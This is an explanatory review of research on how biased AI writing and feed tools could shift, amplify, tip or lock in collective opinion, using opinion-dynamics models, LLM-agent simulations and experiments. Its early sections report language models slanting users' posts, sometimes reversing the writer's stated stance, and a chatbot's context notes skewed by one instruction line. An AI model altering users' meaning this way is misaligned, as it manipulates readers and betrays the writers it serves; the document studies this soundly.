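An *agent-based model* simulates many individuals who each follow set rules, so that researchers can observe the collective result. Such a model can follow a mild AI bias through many rounds of conversation among tens of thousands of people, which would be very hard to do with a real population. Some simulated societies change gradually under a biased AI and others change suddenly, mostly because their designers chose different rules for how people influence one another.

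### How AI tools slant what people write and read

The most detailed of these simulations starts from a measured bias. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models from five families to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics. They supplied human-written arguments and tweets and told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning.

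They then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), using five classifiers that compare its wording with texts of known stance. Together the classifiers sorted 87 to 90 percent of the human texts correctly. The bias is the edited post's score minus the original's.

Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, moved tweets towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, and most other models leaned the same way. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), the researchers' own summary of the work, lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions the models favoured, and atheism and the death penalty among those they pushed against. The models' stated opinions were poor predictors of their edits (the correlation was 0.41). For example, the models spoke well of atheism when asked,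 but tended to edit posts against it.

Some edits reversed the writer's position. GPT-5.6 Luna turned 19 percent of posts opposing feminism into posts supporting it, and 1 percent of supporting posts into opposing ones. For Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 61 percent and 0.4 percent. Tsirtsis and colleagues left reversed posts out of their main results because few users would publish them, but including them did not change the pattern.

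The scores measure the classifiers' confidence, so a tidier sentence may score further from the middle without expressing a stronger view. But tidying should affect both sides of a debate alike, so it can't easily explain a lean towards one side. The bias also shifted in the expected direction when the researchers told Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views.

AI can also slant what people read. X has an "Explain this post" button, which gives readers three points of context from the AI model Grok. The researchers ran X's published instructions on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, five times each, and had GPT-5.4 classify the resulting 1,170 claims. Of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts, 35 percent supported the post and 10 percent opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half were supportive and 4 percent were opposed. In their statistical model, Grok was 24 percentage points more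 likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95 percent interval 9 to 38).

Most of this gap came from one sentence in the instructions, which calls for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Adding it to the other three guidelines widened the gap by 20 points, and without it Grok had no statistically significant lean. The test covered only one topic and used posts from 2016, but it shows how easily a platform could create or reverse a shared nudge. Grok's nudge on abortion was also in the opposite direction to that of the editing models, which moved posts towards the pro-choice side.

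### What averaging does to a small bias

To study where such a slant might lead, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard model of how opinions spread. Each person has a starting opinion that always keeps some influence on them. In every round, their new opinion is a weighted average of that starting opinion, with weight λ (their *stubbornness*), and the opinions they see others express, with weight 1 − λ.

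The AI edits every post before others see it. In the simplest version, an edited post expresses m × (the writer's opinion) + (1 − m) × ν, where ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged. A smaller m means a stronger pull towards ν. This has the same effect as giving everyone an extra neighbour whose opinion is always ν.

Suppose opinions run from 0 to 100, the population's average is 40, the AI's neutral point is 80 and m is 0.9. The AI moves the average post a tenth of the way from 40 to 80, to 44. This four-point shift is the *one-off bias*. If λ is 0.3, people give 70 percent of the weight to the posts they see, so the average opinion rises by 2.8 points.

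In the next round people write from these higher opinions. The AI passes on 90 percent of the rise and readers give it 70 percent of the weight, so it adds another 63 percent of 2.8, or about 1.8 points. The round after that adds 1.1. The rounds add up to 7.6 points, about 1.9 times the one-off bias. The general formula for this amplification factor is:

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.9, the formula gives 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9. It is exact if everyone is equally stubborn and has as much influence on others as others have on them. The table shows its results for the same population with different levels of stubbornness, and with an AI that pulls twice as hard.

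| Stubbornness (λ) | Amplification factor when m = 0.9 | Final shift when m = 0.9 (one-off bias of 4 points) | Final shift when m = 0.8 (one-off bias of 8 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 18.9 points | 25.7 points |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 7.6 points | 12.7 points |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.6 points | 6.7 points |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.6 points | 3.2 points |

Social influence enlarges the bias only if people are fairly open to one another. When m is 0.9, the amplification factor falls below 1 once λ passes about 0.47, because repetition doesn't make up for how much stubborn people discount a slanted post.

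In every row, doubling the AI's pull less than doubles the shift in opinion. The average opinion can never pass the AI's neutral point, so each further increase in the pull has less distance left over which to move it. In a population approaching a tipping point, by contrast, each increase in the pull has a larger effect than the last.

### The same bias on real networks

Real edits don't follow a straight line, and not everyone uses AI to write, so Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated Gemma's pattern of edits on each topic and simulated its effect on parts of three real social networks. The main one was a Twitter network of about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower links. In most runs, 60 percent of users had the AI edit every post, and the simulation lasted 100 rounds.

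Average opinion always moved towards the AI's side, and further on topics where the AI's bias was stronger. On abortion, the shift was largest when users were not stubborn and opinion was almost evenly divided, with the AI favouring the smaller side. The long-run shift was at most 8.9 times the one-off bias.

The factor of 8.9 is an extreme. In the simple formula the factor cannot exceed (1 − λ)/λ, so reaching 8.9 would require λ, the weight people give their own starting opinion, to be about a tenth or less. Even a large multiple of a very small bias can be a modest shift.

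The simulated users never reject an edit, and readers take every post at face value. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) reports that experiments support the Friedkin–Johnsen model for small and medium-sized groups, but the simulated network has 81,000 people. Real AI tools also don't stay fixed for the length of a simulation. LinkedIn, for example, dropped its AI post improver in 2026, after more than two years.

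In one variant, people became less stubborn the further their contacts' posts were from their own starting opinions. Opinion moved less towards the AI's side when stubbornness was more flexible, although one might have expected a runaway effect.

### Why averaging cannot tip a population

The straight-line version of this model can't produce a jump, however large the amplification. A one-point rise in average opinion leads to a further rise of m(1 − λ) points in the next round, which is 0.63 in the example. This number corresponds to f, the slope of the threshold distribution, and it is always below 1 because everyone gives some weight to their starting opinion. Each round's change is therefore smaller than the last. Tsirtsis and colleagues proved that the population has exactly one equilibrium and approaches it from any position. A small increase in the AI's bias moves that equilibrium slightly.

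Yes-or-no choices behave differently. If someone's support for a strike rises from 49 to 51, this barely affects their contacts in an averaging model. But if that person joins the strike at 50, their visible behaviour changes completely, which is why threshold models can produce sudden shifts. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) applies a two-option model of this kind, which also has a tipping boundary, to groups of AI agents.

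In the same society, opinions could follow an averaging model while actions follow a threshold model. Suppose each one-point rise in opinion lowers people's thresholds by one point. A one-off bias of 0.2 points would not tip the clustered population from the earlier example, which needs a nudge of 0.34. But if conversation first amplifies the bias 1.9 times, to 0.38, the population tips. An averaging model alone could correctly forecast the change in opinion but miss the change in behaviour.

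AI could also make a jump possible by reducing the differences between people. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* describes an averaging model in which an AI platform learns from people's opinions and its predictions then influence those opinions. Even perfectly accurate predictions drew opinions together and produced consensus on networks where disagreement would otherwise have lasted. If thresholds converged in the same way, a population whose thresholds have a standard deviation of 45 points, which is too diverse to jump, could jump after that spread shrank by a fifth, to 36.

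The proof that there is only one equilibrium doesn't cover edits that exaggerate, as some of the published examples do. When Llama 3.1 8B rewrote a mildly feminist tweet, the tweet's score rose from 0.70 to 0.97. If everyone starts at 48 and λ is 0.3, an AI that doubles every post's distance from the midpoint of 50 and then adds a one-point lean towards "in favour" would move the population to about 14, while a three-point lean would move it to about 84. Each one-point change in opinion leads to a change of 1.4 points in the next round, so the changes grow until posts reach an end of the scale.

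Everyone in this example starts with the same opinion, and a real mixture of people would make the jump more gradual or remove it. In the network simulations, average opinion settled under every pattern of edits. But each population was simulated from only one set of starting opinions, so the runs could not have revealed a second equilibrium.

### What it takes for a simulated society to jump

Other models of AI and society do show abrupt changes, and each includes an assumption that makes them possible. In *Human-AI ecosystem with abrupt changes as a function of the composition* (2022), the prevailing opinion can flip suddenly as the share of AI agents in a population grows. In some settings a very small share is enough, particularly when humans interact less with one another.

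Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, modelled how errors spread when people pass them on to one another, correct some of them and pick up others from an AI that retrains on what people believe. In the model, errors grow without limit if total amplification is above a critical level and die out if it is below.

Suppose sharing multiplies errors by 1.2 in each round, people correct 10 percent of them, and 30 percent of people's information comes from the AI. Human sharing then carries forward 0.9 × 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.756 of the errors, and the AI can add up to 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The total, 1.026, is above 1, so errors grow. If the AI did not retrain, errors would level off, since 0.756 is below 1. Filtering out about a tenth of the AI's errors would also stop the growth.

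This result assumes that human sharing multiplies errors faster than people correct them. Without AI, errors in the example would grow by 8 percent a round (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). The AI repeats its errors without multiplying them, so replacing some human sharing with AI lowers the total. Under Bos and Bosi's formulas, AI can't destabilise a society that would correct its errors without it, though it may fail to stabilise a society that wouldn't.

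The size of the AI's initial bias doesn't affect whether errors grow here either, since any error grows above the critical level and shrinks below it. The growth can be slow. If the AI keeps nine-tenths of its previous error each time it retrains, errors in the example take about 94 rounds to double. The equations are approximate and apply only to beliefs close to the truth, so they can't describe where the growth would end.

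*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) studies chatbots that flatter users by reinforcing their existing beliefs. In the model, each person's belief can settle in either of two stable states, one false and one true, and people also conform to their contacts. The paper analyses a jump from the false state to the true one. A few well-connected "teachers" gradually move towards the truth until the false state ceases to exist, and everyone else then moves to the true state.

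The two states come from the assumed effect of a chatbot on a single person, even without contact between people. They exist only if the chatbot's reinforcement exceeds a threshold, which is about 1.13 at the settings listed for the paper's example runs. Those settings put the reinforcement at 1.0, so the runs should show a smooth recovery rather than a jump. Attention to the teachers also makes a jump less likely, because people who listen to them enough follow them. The model is useful for working out how to help a population that is already stuck, and Ghosh and colleagues found that a few fast-moving teachers do better than many slow ones. But it offers little evidence that a mild bias would tip a population into error.

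### Language models in place of people

In all these models, people follow equations. Language models can instead play the people, so that simulated citizens argue in words. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements this way, using versions of Gemma, Qwen and Ministral. Each simulated person had a profile, rated a statement on a five-point scale, and heard other people's ratings and reasons over seven rounds. In most discussions they also consulted an AI adviser instructed to agree with them, disagree with them or stay neutral. Some advisers also knew the person's profile or their latest answer.

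Adding an adviser to a discussion changed the final average rating only slightly in every case. In mixed groups, a neutral adviser changed it by about 0.07 points, and one that disagreed without knowing anything about the user changed it by 0.12. An adviser that disagreed and knew the user's profile had the largest effect in these groups, at 0.21 points, or about 5 percent of the scale. In groups of similar people, even a neutral adviser changed the average by 0.12 points, probably because it interrupted their habit of reinforcing one another.

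These results are only loosely relevant to an AI that nudges everyone in the same direction. An adviser that disagrees with everyone pushes supporters one way and opponents the other, so much of its influence cancels out in the average. The measure also ignores the direction of each change, so random variation alone would produce a difference above zero. The researchers did not vary the strength of a bias, so they could not see whether the response was smooth or abrupt.

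Grisold and Schneider present their findings as hypotheses to test on people, though they suggest that regulators might require AI advisers to be instructed to be neutral. Results from their three models were broadly similar on which kinds of adviser had the most effect, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.96, but much less similar on which statements people would change their minds about, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.38.

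Models can differ much more sharply than this. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, had groups of ten agents discuss subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. They repeated the experiment with six language models, keeping everything else the same. The standard deviation of the agents' opinions, on a scale from −1 to 1, began at 0.47. It ended at 0.08 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, close to consensus, and at 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 5.

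Discussion did not cause all of the movement in opinions. When agents answered the questionnaire repeatedly without hearing from other agents, the spread of opinions rose to 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and fell to 0.14 for Claude Opus 5. In another test, agents started with firm opposing positions. All of the Claude Opus 5 agents stayed on their own side when left alone, but only 60 percent did so after a discussion.

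The choice of AI model affected which theory of opinion fitted best. The Friedkin–Johnsen model best fitted three of the six simulated societies. Claude Sonnet 5's society fitted a model in which opinions move towards the extremes, although on a second issue, the four-day week, it fitted Friedkin–Johnsen as well. A researcher could therefore conclude that opinions in a society average out or that they polarise, depending on which company's model simulated the citizens. The groups were small and the researchers ran only three to five repetitions of each, but the order of the AI models from most to least convergent was similar on both issues.

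Simulated populations can also lean towards an opinion from the start, and a researcher studying a biased adviser could easily mistake that lean for the adviser's influence. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) describes a population of agents that considered whether AI automation will cause mass unemployment. The agents already leaned towards agreeing. The population moved strongly towards agreement when the influential agents were a mixture of neutral and agreeing, but only to neutral when they were a mixture of neutral and disagreeing.

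Making each simulated individual more realistic may not make the group's behaviour accurate. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) used 9,455 recorded discussions among AI agents to fit simple statistical models of how an agent's opinion changes. Adding the opinions of an agent's neighbours improved predictions of that agent's next opinion change in all 16 settings he tested. It improved forecasts for whole groups less reliably, and the gains depended on whether the questions and networks were new. A group forecast builds on its own earlier predictions, so small errors can accumulate. Itkin compared his models with the behaviour of AI agents, and he notes that reproducing that behaviour would not show that the agents resemble people.

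Errors of this kind matter most near a tipping point. If simulated people's thresholds were on average 0.35 points too low, the forecast for the diverse population from the earlier example would barely change, but the clustered population would wrongly appear to tip. A simulation could therefore be accurate enough to forecast gradual change but too inaccurate to predict a jump.

There is also no standard correction for the difference between AI agents and people. In the experiments described earlier, agents herded more than people when recommending songs but less when trading, and the size of the committed minority that could change their conventions depended heavily on the model. A forecast that a biased adviser would tip a human population would be more believable if the same agents had already been shown to tip at about the same point as people.

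## If the AI bias is removed, does society go back?

An AI company can correct a bias it finds in its assistant in the next update, but the behaviour that the bias helped to spread may not return to its old level. *Hysteresis* is when a change persists after its cause has gone and takes a much larger opposite push to reverse. Some populations in threshold models show it and others don't. It is hard to identify among real people because other things can also make a change last.

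### A crowd that stays tipped

The clustered population from the earlier example has thresholds that average 25 points, with a standard deviation of 12. Participation starts at 4 percent, and a nudge of 0.35 points raises it to nearly 100 percent. If the nudge then ends and everyone's threshold returns to its old value, nobody drops out, because participation now exceeds practically everyone's threshold. The old thresholds allowed two stable levels of participation, and the nudge moved the population from the lower to the higher.

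The table shows what happens if something then raises everyone's threshold.

| Mean threshold | Participation if the population never tipped | Participation after it has tipped |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4% | nearly 100% |
| 30 | 0.7% | nearly 100% |
| 50 | almost none | nearly 100% |
| 70 | almost none | 99% |
| 75 | almost none | 96% |
| 76 | almost none | almost none |

Participation collapses once the mean passes about 75.3. Reversing the change therefore takes a push of 50 points, more than 140 times the nudge that caused it. A brief mass walkout would also work if it brought participation below about 8.6 percent, the level below which the original crowd shrinks back to 4 percent.

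Correcting the assistant undoes the nudge's effect only if it happens before participation reaches the same 8.6 percent. With the 0.35-point nudge, reaching that level takes about 130 rounds of people reacting to one another. After that, correction changes nothing, and everyone else joins in about ten more rounds. With a one-point nudge, participation reaches 8.6 percent after about six rounds.

The diverse population, whose thresholds have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 50, always returns to its original level of participation because it has only one equilibrium. A five-point nudge raises participation from 50 to 67 percent. After the nudge ends, participation falls to 58 percent after three rounds, 54 after six and 51 after twelve. If a round takes a month, someone who checked after three months would find about half the change remaining and might wrongly call it permanent.

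Ending a nudge can also reveal tipping points that national averages hide. In the earlier example of 1,000 communities, a one-point nudge raises average participation by about two points, as it might in a society that responds smoothly. When the nudge ends, participation in the smooth society returns to its original level, while in the example nearly all of the increase remains because the 20 or so communities that tipped stay tipped.

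Chance could in principle return a tipped population to its old state. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) describes a model with a similar loop, in which random fluctuations in a finite population can trigger a jump before the tipping point is reached. But Bouchaud shows that such fluctuations shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of population size, and he warns that a society may take an extremely long time to reach a better outcome.

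### Other reasons a change can last

People may be slow to forget, in which case the change shrinks without any opposite push. Part of the cause may also remain. After a company corrects its assistant, the articles and code that people wrote with the old version are still online, where readers and later AI models will find them. People can also grow attached to what they have been doing, even if nobody else influences them, which Bouchaud calls habit formation.

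In the clustered population, by contrast, most people would go back if enough others did. To show that a real change is of this kind, researchers would need to remove the whole cause, wait long enough to rule out slow forgetting, and check whether people would still return if they saw others return.

### AI agents that stay converted

The clearest experimental example of hysteresis comes from groups of AI agents, not people. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, Giordano De Marzo and colleagues put 50 copies of one language model in a group and had them choose between two opposing opinions. At each step, one agent saw what all the others supported and chose again, with no memory of earlier steps. The researchers measured how agents responded to the majority for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from gun control versus gun rights to pizza versus pasta.

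Two numbers described almost every combination of model and topic. Conformity, β, is how strongly agents follow the majority, and bias, h, is how far they lean towards one opinion whatever the majority supports. The chance that an agent picks the first opinion is:

½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m runs from −1 (everyone supports the second opinion) to 1 (everyone supports the first). This is a threshold curve in different units. Its steepest slope is β, which we called f in earlier sections, and a bias of 0.2 has the same effect as a ten-point shared nudge.

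A group can get stuck on the opinion its members lean against only if β is above 1 and the bias is small enough. When β is 2, the bias must be below about 0.27. More than 60 percent of the opinion pairs met both conditions for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60 percent for a small Gemini model and 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues checked the formula by starting groups with 95 percent of agents holding the opinion they leaned against. The formula separated the groups that kept that opinion from those that returned to the other.

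They then added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. On whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex, 35 stubborn agents moved a group of 50 to the opinion it leaned against, and the group stayed there after they were removed. On renewable energy, 225 stubborn agents also moved a group of 50, but the group returned to its original opinion once they were removed, because the group's bias was too strong for a second stable state to exist.

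For the gender question, the researchers also traced the whole loop, moving in steps from 30 stubborn agents on one side to 30 on the other and back again. With no stubborn agents present, the group could hold either opinion, depending on which side had influenced it last. Delay may explain part of this difference, because the average agent chose only once at each step before the measurements began. The withdrawal experiment is therefore better evidence of hysteresis than the loop.

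Rewording the instructions didn't change the shape of the curve but changed which topics could get stuck. Larger and more capable models tended to follow the majority more closely, the opposite of what happened among agents recommending songs. The agents in this experiment saw only a list of positions, without arguments. People remember why they changed their minds and talk to those who disagree, so the experiment can't show how often human groups would stay tipped.

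How long an influence lasts can matter as well as its strength. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) describes a simulated population of humans in which 80 opposing AI agents appeared and then left. A shift of 1 percent remained at the end of the simulation when the agents left at step 10, compared with 5.5 percent when they left at step 30.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

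The best evidence on people concerns a feed algorithm rather than a chatbot. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on active American users of X in the summer of 2023. Users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two feeds and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

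The algorithm had a mild political lean, with conservative posts making up about 17 percent of what it showed, compared with 15 percent in the chronological feed. Switching it on changed the views of people who had not been using it, but switching it off had no comparable effect on people who had.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (1,206 people) | Algorithm switched off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
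| Gave priority to issues Republicans emphasise | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant, but none of those in the last column are. The second group was three times as large, so the study should have detected a reversal of similar size. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side.

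Gauthier and colleagues give a simpler explanation than hysteresis for the unequal effects. People who tried the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, and those accounts would stay in their feeds if they later switched it off. Among people who had started with the chronological feed, those who tried the algorithm ended up with 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feed than those who had not. Switching off the algorithm therefore did not fully remove the cause. Studies that paid people to leave Facebook, which also removes the accounts they follow, have found some political effects, and one in 2018 found that leaving reduced polarisation.

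Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off. The two columns describe different people. People who had chosen the chronological feed may have been easier to influence for reasons the researchers could not measure, although adjusting for age, education and other known differences did not change the result. A better test would switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people, and reset the followed accounts for half of them.

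AI assistants could have similar lasting effects. A developer who chooses a database on an assistant's advice will probably still be using it after the assistant stops favoring it, even if the market as a whole has not locked in to that database.

### What people keep after the AI has gone

People can keep making a biased AI's errors after they stop using it. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment by Vicente and colleagues in which 86 medical students classified simulated cases. Some had help from an AI that was consistently wrong about one type of case. When they later worked alone, they misclassified 26 percent of those cases, compared with 1 percent for students who had never had the AI. They also applied the error to ambiguous cases they had not seen before. Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute had found a similar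 effect with a simulated diagnosis task, both with university students and in online experiments (*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*).

Warnings can prevent people from picking up some of an AI's bias. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, told some participants that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80 percent were correct. The first group picked up less of the bias, although the two statements mean the same thing. But in a later experiment, people who received a warning and AI help still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

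A change in beliefs can appear to fade faster than it does. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen with 375 people who held strong misconceptions about psychology. Some discussed their misconception with an AI that corrected it, while a control group had a neutral conversation with an AI. Straight afterwards, belief in the misconception was 36.6 points lower in the corrected group than in the control group, on a scale of 0 to 100. Two months later the gap was 20.8 points, but the corrected group had moved only 6 points back towards their old belief. Most of the narrowing came from the control group, whose belief had weakened without any correction.

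Persuasion by chatbots mostly fades within months, which suggests slow forgetting. But these experiments treated people separately, so they can't show what happens when a person's friends have changed their minds too and keep reinforcing the new view.

### Lock-in through mutual trust

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a belief that AI and its users keep reinforcing. In the model, many people estimate the same quantity. In every round, each person receives new evidence and combines it with the estimate of an AI that learns from everyone's beliefs. People treat the AI as an independent source, although it partly repeats what they told it, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

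The outcome depends on the number of people multiplied by the AI's trust in each person and by each person's trust in the AI, where trust is the fraction of full weight given to the other's stated belief. If the product is below 1, everyone eventually finds the truth, and if it is above 1, they become ever more confident in a false answer. With 100 people, the product reaches 1 when both levels of trust are 0.1.

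Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but in their model it lasts only as long as trust stays high enough. In each round, their equations multiply the influence of old beliefs by the square root of the product, so at a product of 1.1 that influence grows by 4.9 percent. If people then trusted the AI less and the product fell to 0.9, the influence would shrink by 5.1 percent a round while new evidence kept accumulating. The group would find the truth after roughly as many rounds as the lock-in had lasted.

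Qiu and colleagues found mixed evidence from real users. They analysed about 838,000 conversations from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT models. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in people's messages fell over time for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards after each of three model updates, though the result was weak by some measures. They call this early-stage evidence. A narrower range of ideas is also much less than lock-in, and the data cannot show whether variety would recover if people stopped using the chatbot.

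### When accurate advice destroys shared knowledge

A population can also get stuck because of an unbiased AI. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Case knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. People learn both when they study a problem, but they study for the sake of their own case and ignore the benefit to others.

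An AI that gives accurate advice on individual cases makes study less worthwhile, so people add less to general knowledge. That knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes, and as it shrinks, studying a case becomes even less worthwhile. This loop can end in a state called *knowledge collapse*, in which nobody has enough general knowledge to use the AI's advice, even though the advice is excellent.

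Such a trap can exist only if effort falls by more than 4 percent when the reward for it falls by 1 percent. If people respond less than that, better AI advice erodes shared knowledge gradually, without a trap. Compulsory training, as in medicine, makes effort less sensitive to rewards. The analysis is purely theoretical, and no measurement shows that real professions exceed that 4 percent threshold.

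An example shows why the remedy has two phases. Suppose effort falls by about 5 percent for each 1 percent cut in its reward, and that without AI people get the general part of a problem right 68 percent of the time. With the model's other settings chosen to put society near its tipping point, this accuracy falls to 51 percent as AI advice cuts the reward for study by 3.6 percent. Any larger cut eventually brings accuracy to zero. If a regulator then bans the advice, knowledge recovers only if accuracy is still above 32 percent.

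Suppose the regulator wants to keep some of the AI's benefits, so it limits the advice in a way that reduces the reward for study by only 2 percent. Society can then settle at 63 percent, but only if it starts above 38 percent. A society that has fallen to 35 percent would collapse under this limit, although it would recover under a complete ban. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar therefore propose suppressing the advice until people have rebuilt the shared knowledge, then allowing it again with a permanent cap on its accuracy.

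A cap on AI accuracy is hard to set. In very large communities where collapse is possible, the model's formulas put the best level of accuracy at more than 80 percent of the level that causes collapse. A regulator who overestimated the collapse point by a quarter would therefore set the cap beyond it. The danger is smaller where AI adds to general knowledge, as it does in mathematics, where computers can check its proofs. A community can then get stuck with a low level of shared knowledge, but it doesn't lose all of it.

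In other models, too, recovery is hard because people have lost abilities. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), heavy AI use can lower people's skills so far that removing the AI doesn't restore them, and recovery takes apprenticeships or deliberate retraining. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proves that, in one class of financial-market models, markets tip and recover at the same point unless reliance on AI erodes traders' judgment. Threshold models of crowds fall outside that class, since a crowd can stay tipped even if nobody loses a skill.

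How much skill people lose is uncertain. In a school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot scored 5.4 points out of 100 lower than other students on an exam without it. When Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues allowed for the small number of classrooms, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 12.4 points lower to 1.5 points higher, so the loss could be due to chance. The exam also came minutes after the practice, too soon to show a lasting loss or a recovery.

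## Could an approaching tipping point be detected in time?

A jump can be hard to reverse, so an early warning would be valuable. Participation itself gives little warning. In the clustered population from the earlier example, it rises only from 0.7 percent at a mean threshold of 30 points to 4 percent at 25 points, and to about 6 percent just before almost everyone joins. But a population close to tipping should recover more slowly from everyday disturbances, and researchers have looked for this slowing in lakes, tweets and the car market.

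### Why recovery slows

Suppose a news story briefly raises participation one point above its equilibrium. People react to the larger crowd, so in the next round participation is f points above the equilibrium, then f² points, and so on, where f is the slope of the threshold distribution. A share 1 − f of the disturbance disappears in each round. This share, the *recovery rate*, falls to zero at the tipping point, where f reaches 1. The slowing of recovery as the tipping point approaches is called *critical slowing down*.

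Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed the idea in *Nature* in 2009, in a paper that is also a chapter of Dakos's *Expecting the Unexpected* (2011). They explain that recovery usually starts to slow well before the tipping point. Nobody can easily disturb a whole society to time its recovery, but events disturb it constantly, and slow recovery changes measurements of it in two ways. Successive measurements become more alike because each disturbance lasts longer, and their variance rises because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded.

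If disturbances of the same typical size σ keep arriving, the variance is σ²/(1 − f²) when everyone reacts in rounds and σ²/(2(1 − f)) when people react continuously, at different moments. The table shows both formulas applied to the clustered population, scaled so that the variance is 1 at a mean threshold of 30.

| Mean threshold | Participation | Correlation between successive rounds (f) | Recovery rate (1 − f) | Variance if people react in rounds | Variance if people react continuously |
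|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.7% | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| 27 | 1.8% | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 25 | 4.0% | 0.72 | 0.28 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 24.7 | 5.3% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 8.1 |

The variance therefore doubles or triples as the mean falls from 30 to 25. Most of the increase comes near the end of that fall, and the variance at a mean of 27 is much like the variance at 30.

Slow recovery indicates strong amplification, which doesn't always lead to a jump. The diverse population from the earlier example can never jump, yet its recovery rate is only 0.20, lower than the clustered population's at a mean of 25. Variance can also rise without slower recovery. For a survey of a given size, the variance from sampling error is about five times as high when 4 percent of people take part in the behavior as when 0.7 percent do.

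Ecologists have had some success with these signs. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered a lake's food web. Variance and correlation rose more than a year before the lake had completely changed. In another lake, researchers stopped adding nutrients once the indicators passed preset limits, and a growing bloom of cyanobacteria reversed. Results were less clear in five natural lakes that had changed abruptly. Warning signs often appeared, sometimes years ahead, but the indicators agreed poorly with one another.

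### Vaccines and electric cars

In *Critical dynamics in population vaccinating behavior* (2017), Pananos, Bury and colleagues looked for the same signs in public opinion about the measles vaccine. In their model, social norms keep vaccination high until people's fear of the vaccine, relative to their fear of the disease, passes a tipping point and vaccination collapses. But if a small outbreak makes people fear the disease more, the population may move back from the tipping point before vaccination collapses. The model therefore predicts that variance and correlation should rise before an outbreak and fall after it.

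After several years of declining vaccination, California had such an outbreak in 2014–15, which began at Disneyland. Pananos and colleagues sorted measles-related tweets from 2011 to 2016 by their attitude to vaccines and calculated three indicators from the daily counts: the variance, the correlation between successive days, and the standard deviation divided by the mean. For pro-vaccine tweets from California, all three rose before the outbreak and fell afterwards. The variance also rose in two sets of tweets from the whole country, but each of the other indicators rose in only one of them. Google searches generally showed the expected pattern, more strongly in California than nationally.

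Anti-vaccine tweets fitted the pattern less well. The correlation between days rose before the outbreak in only one of the three data sets. Each indicator rose and then fell in only 63 to 67 percent of the model's simulations of pro-vaccine opinion, so the pattern would be missing about a third of the time even if the theory were exactly right. The indicators stayed flat in simulated outbreaks far from the tipping point, which suggests that an ordinary outbreak would not produce the pattern.

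California did not tip, and its vaccination rate began to recover before stricter rules took effect. This fits the theory, but it means nobody can check whether the state had been close to a collapse. Pananos and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish the cause.

Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, applied the method to a change that many people want, the shift to electric cars. They tracked electric cars' daily share of views of used-car adverts on a British website from 2018 to 2023. Spikes of interest caused by outside events faded more slowly over time, and both the variance and the correlation rose. The researchers consider this consistent with an approaching tipping point, after which electric cars would dominate the market.

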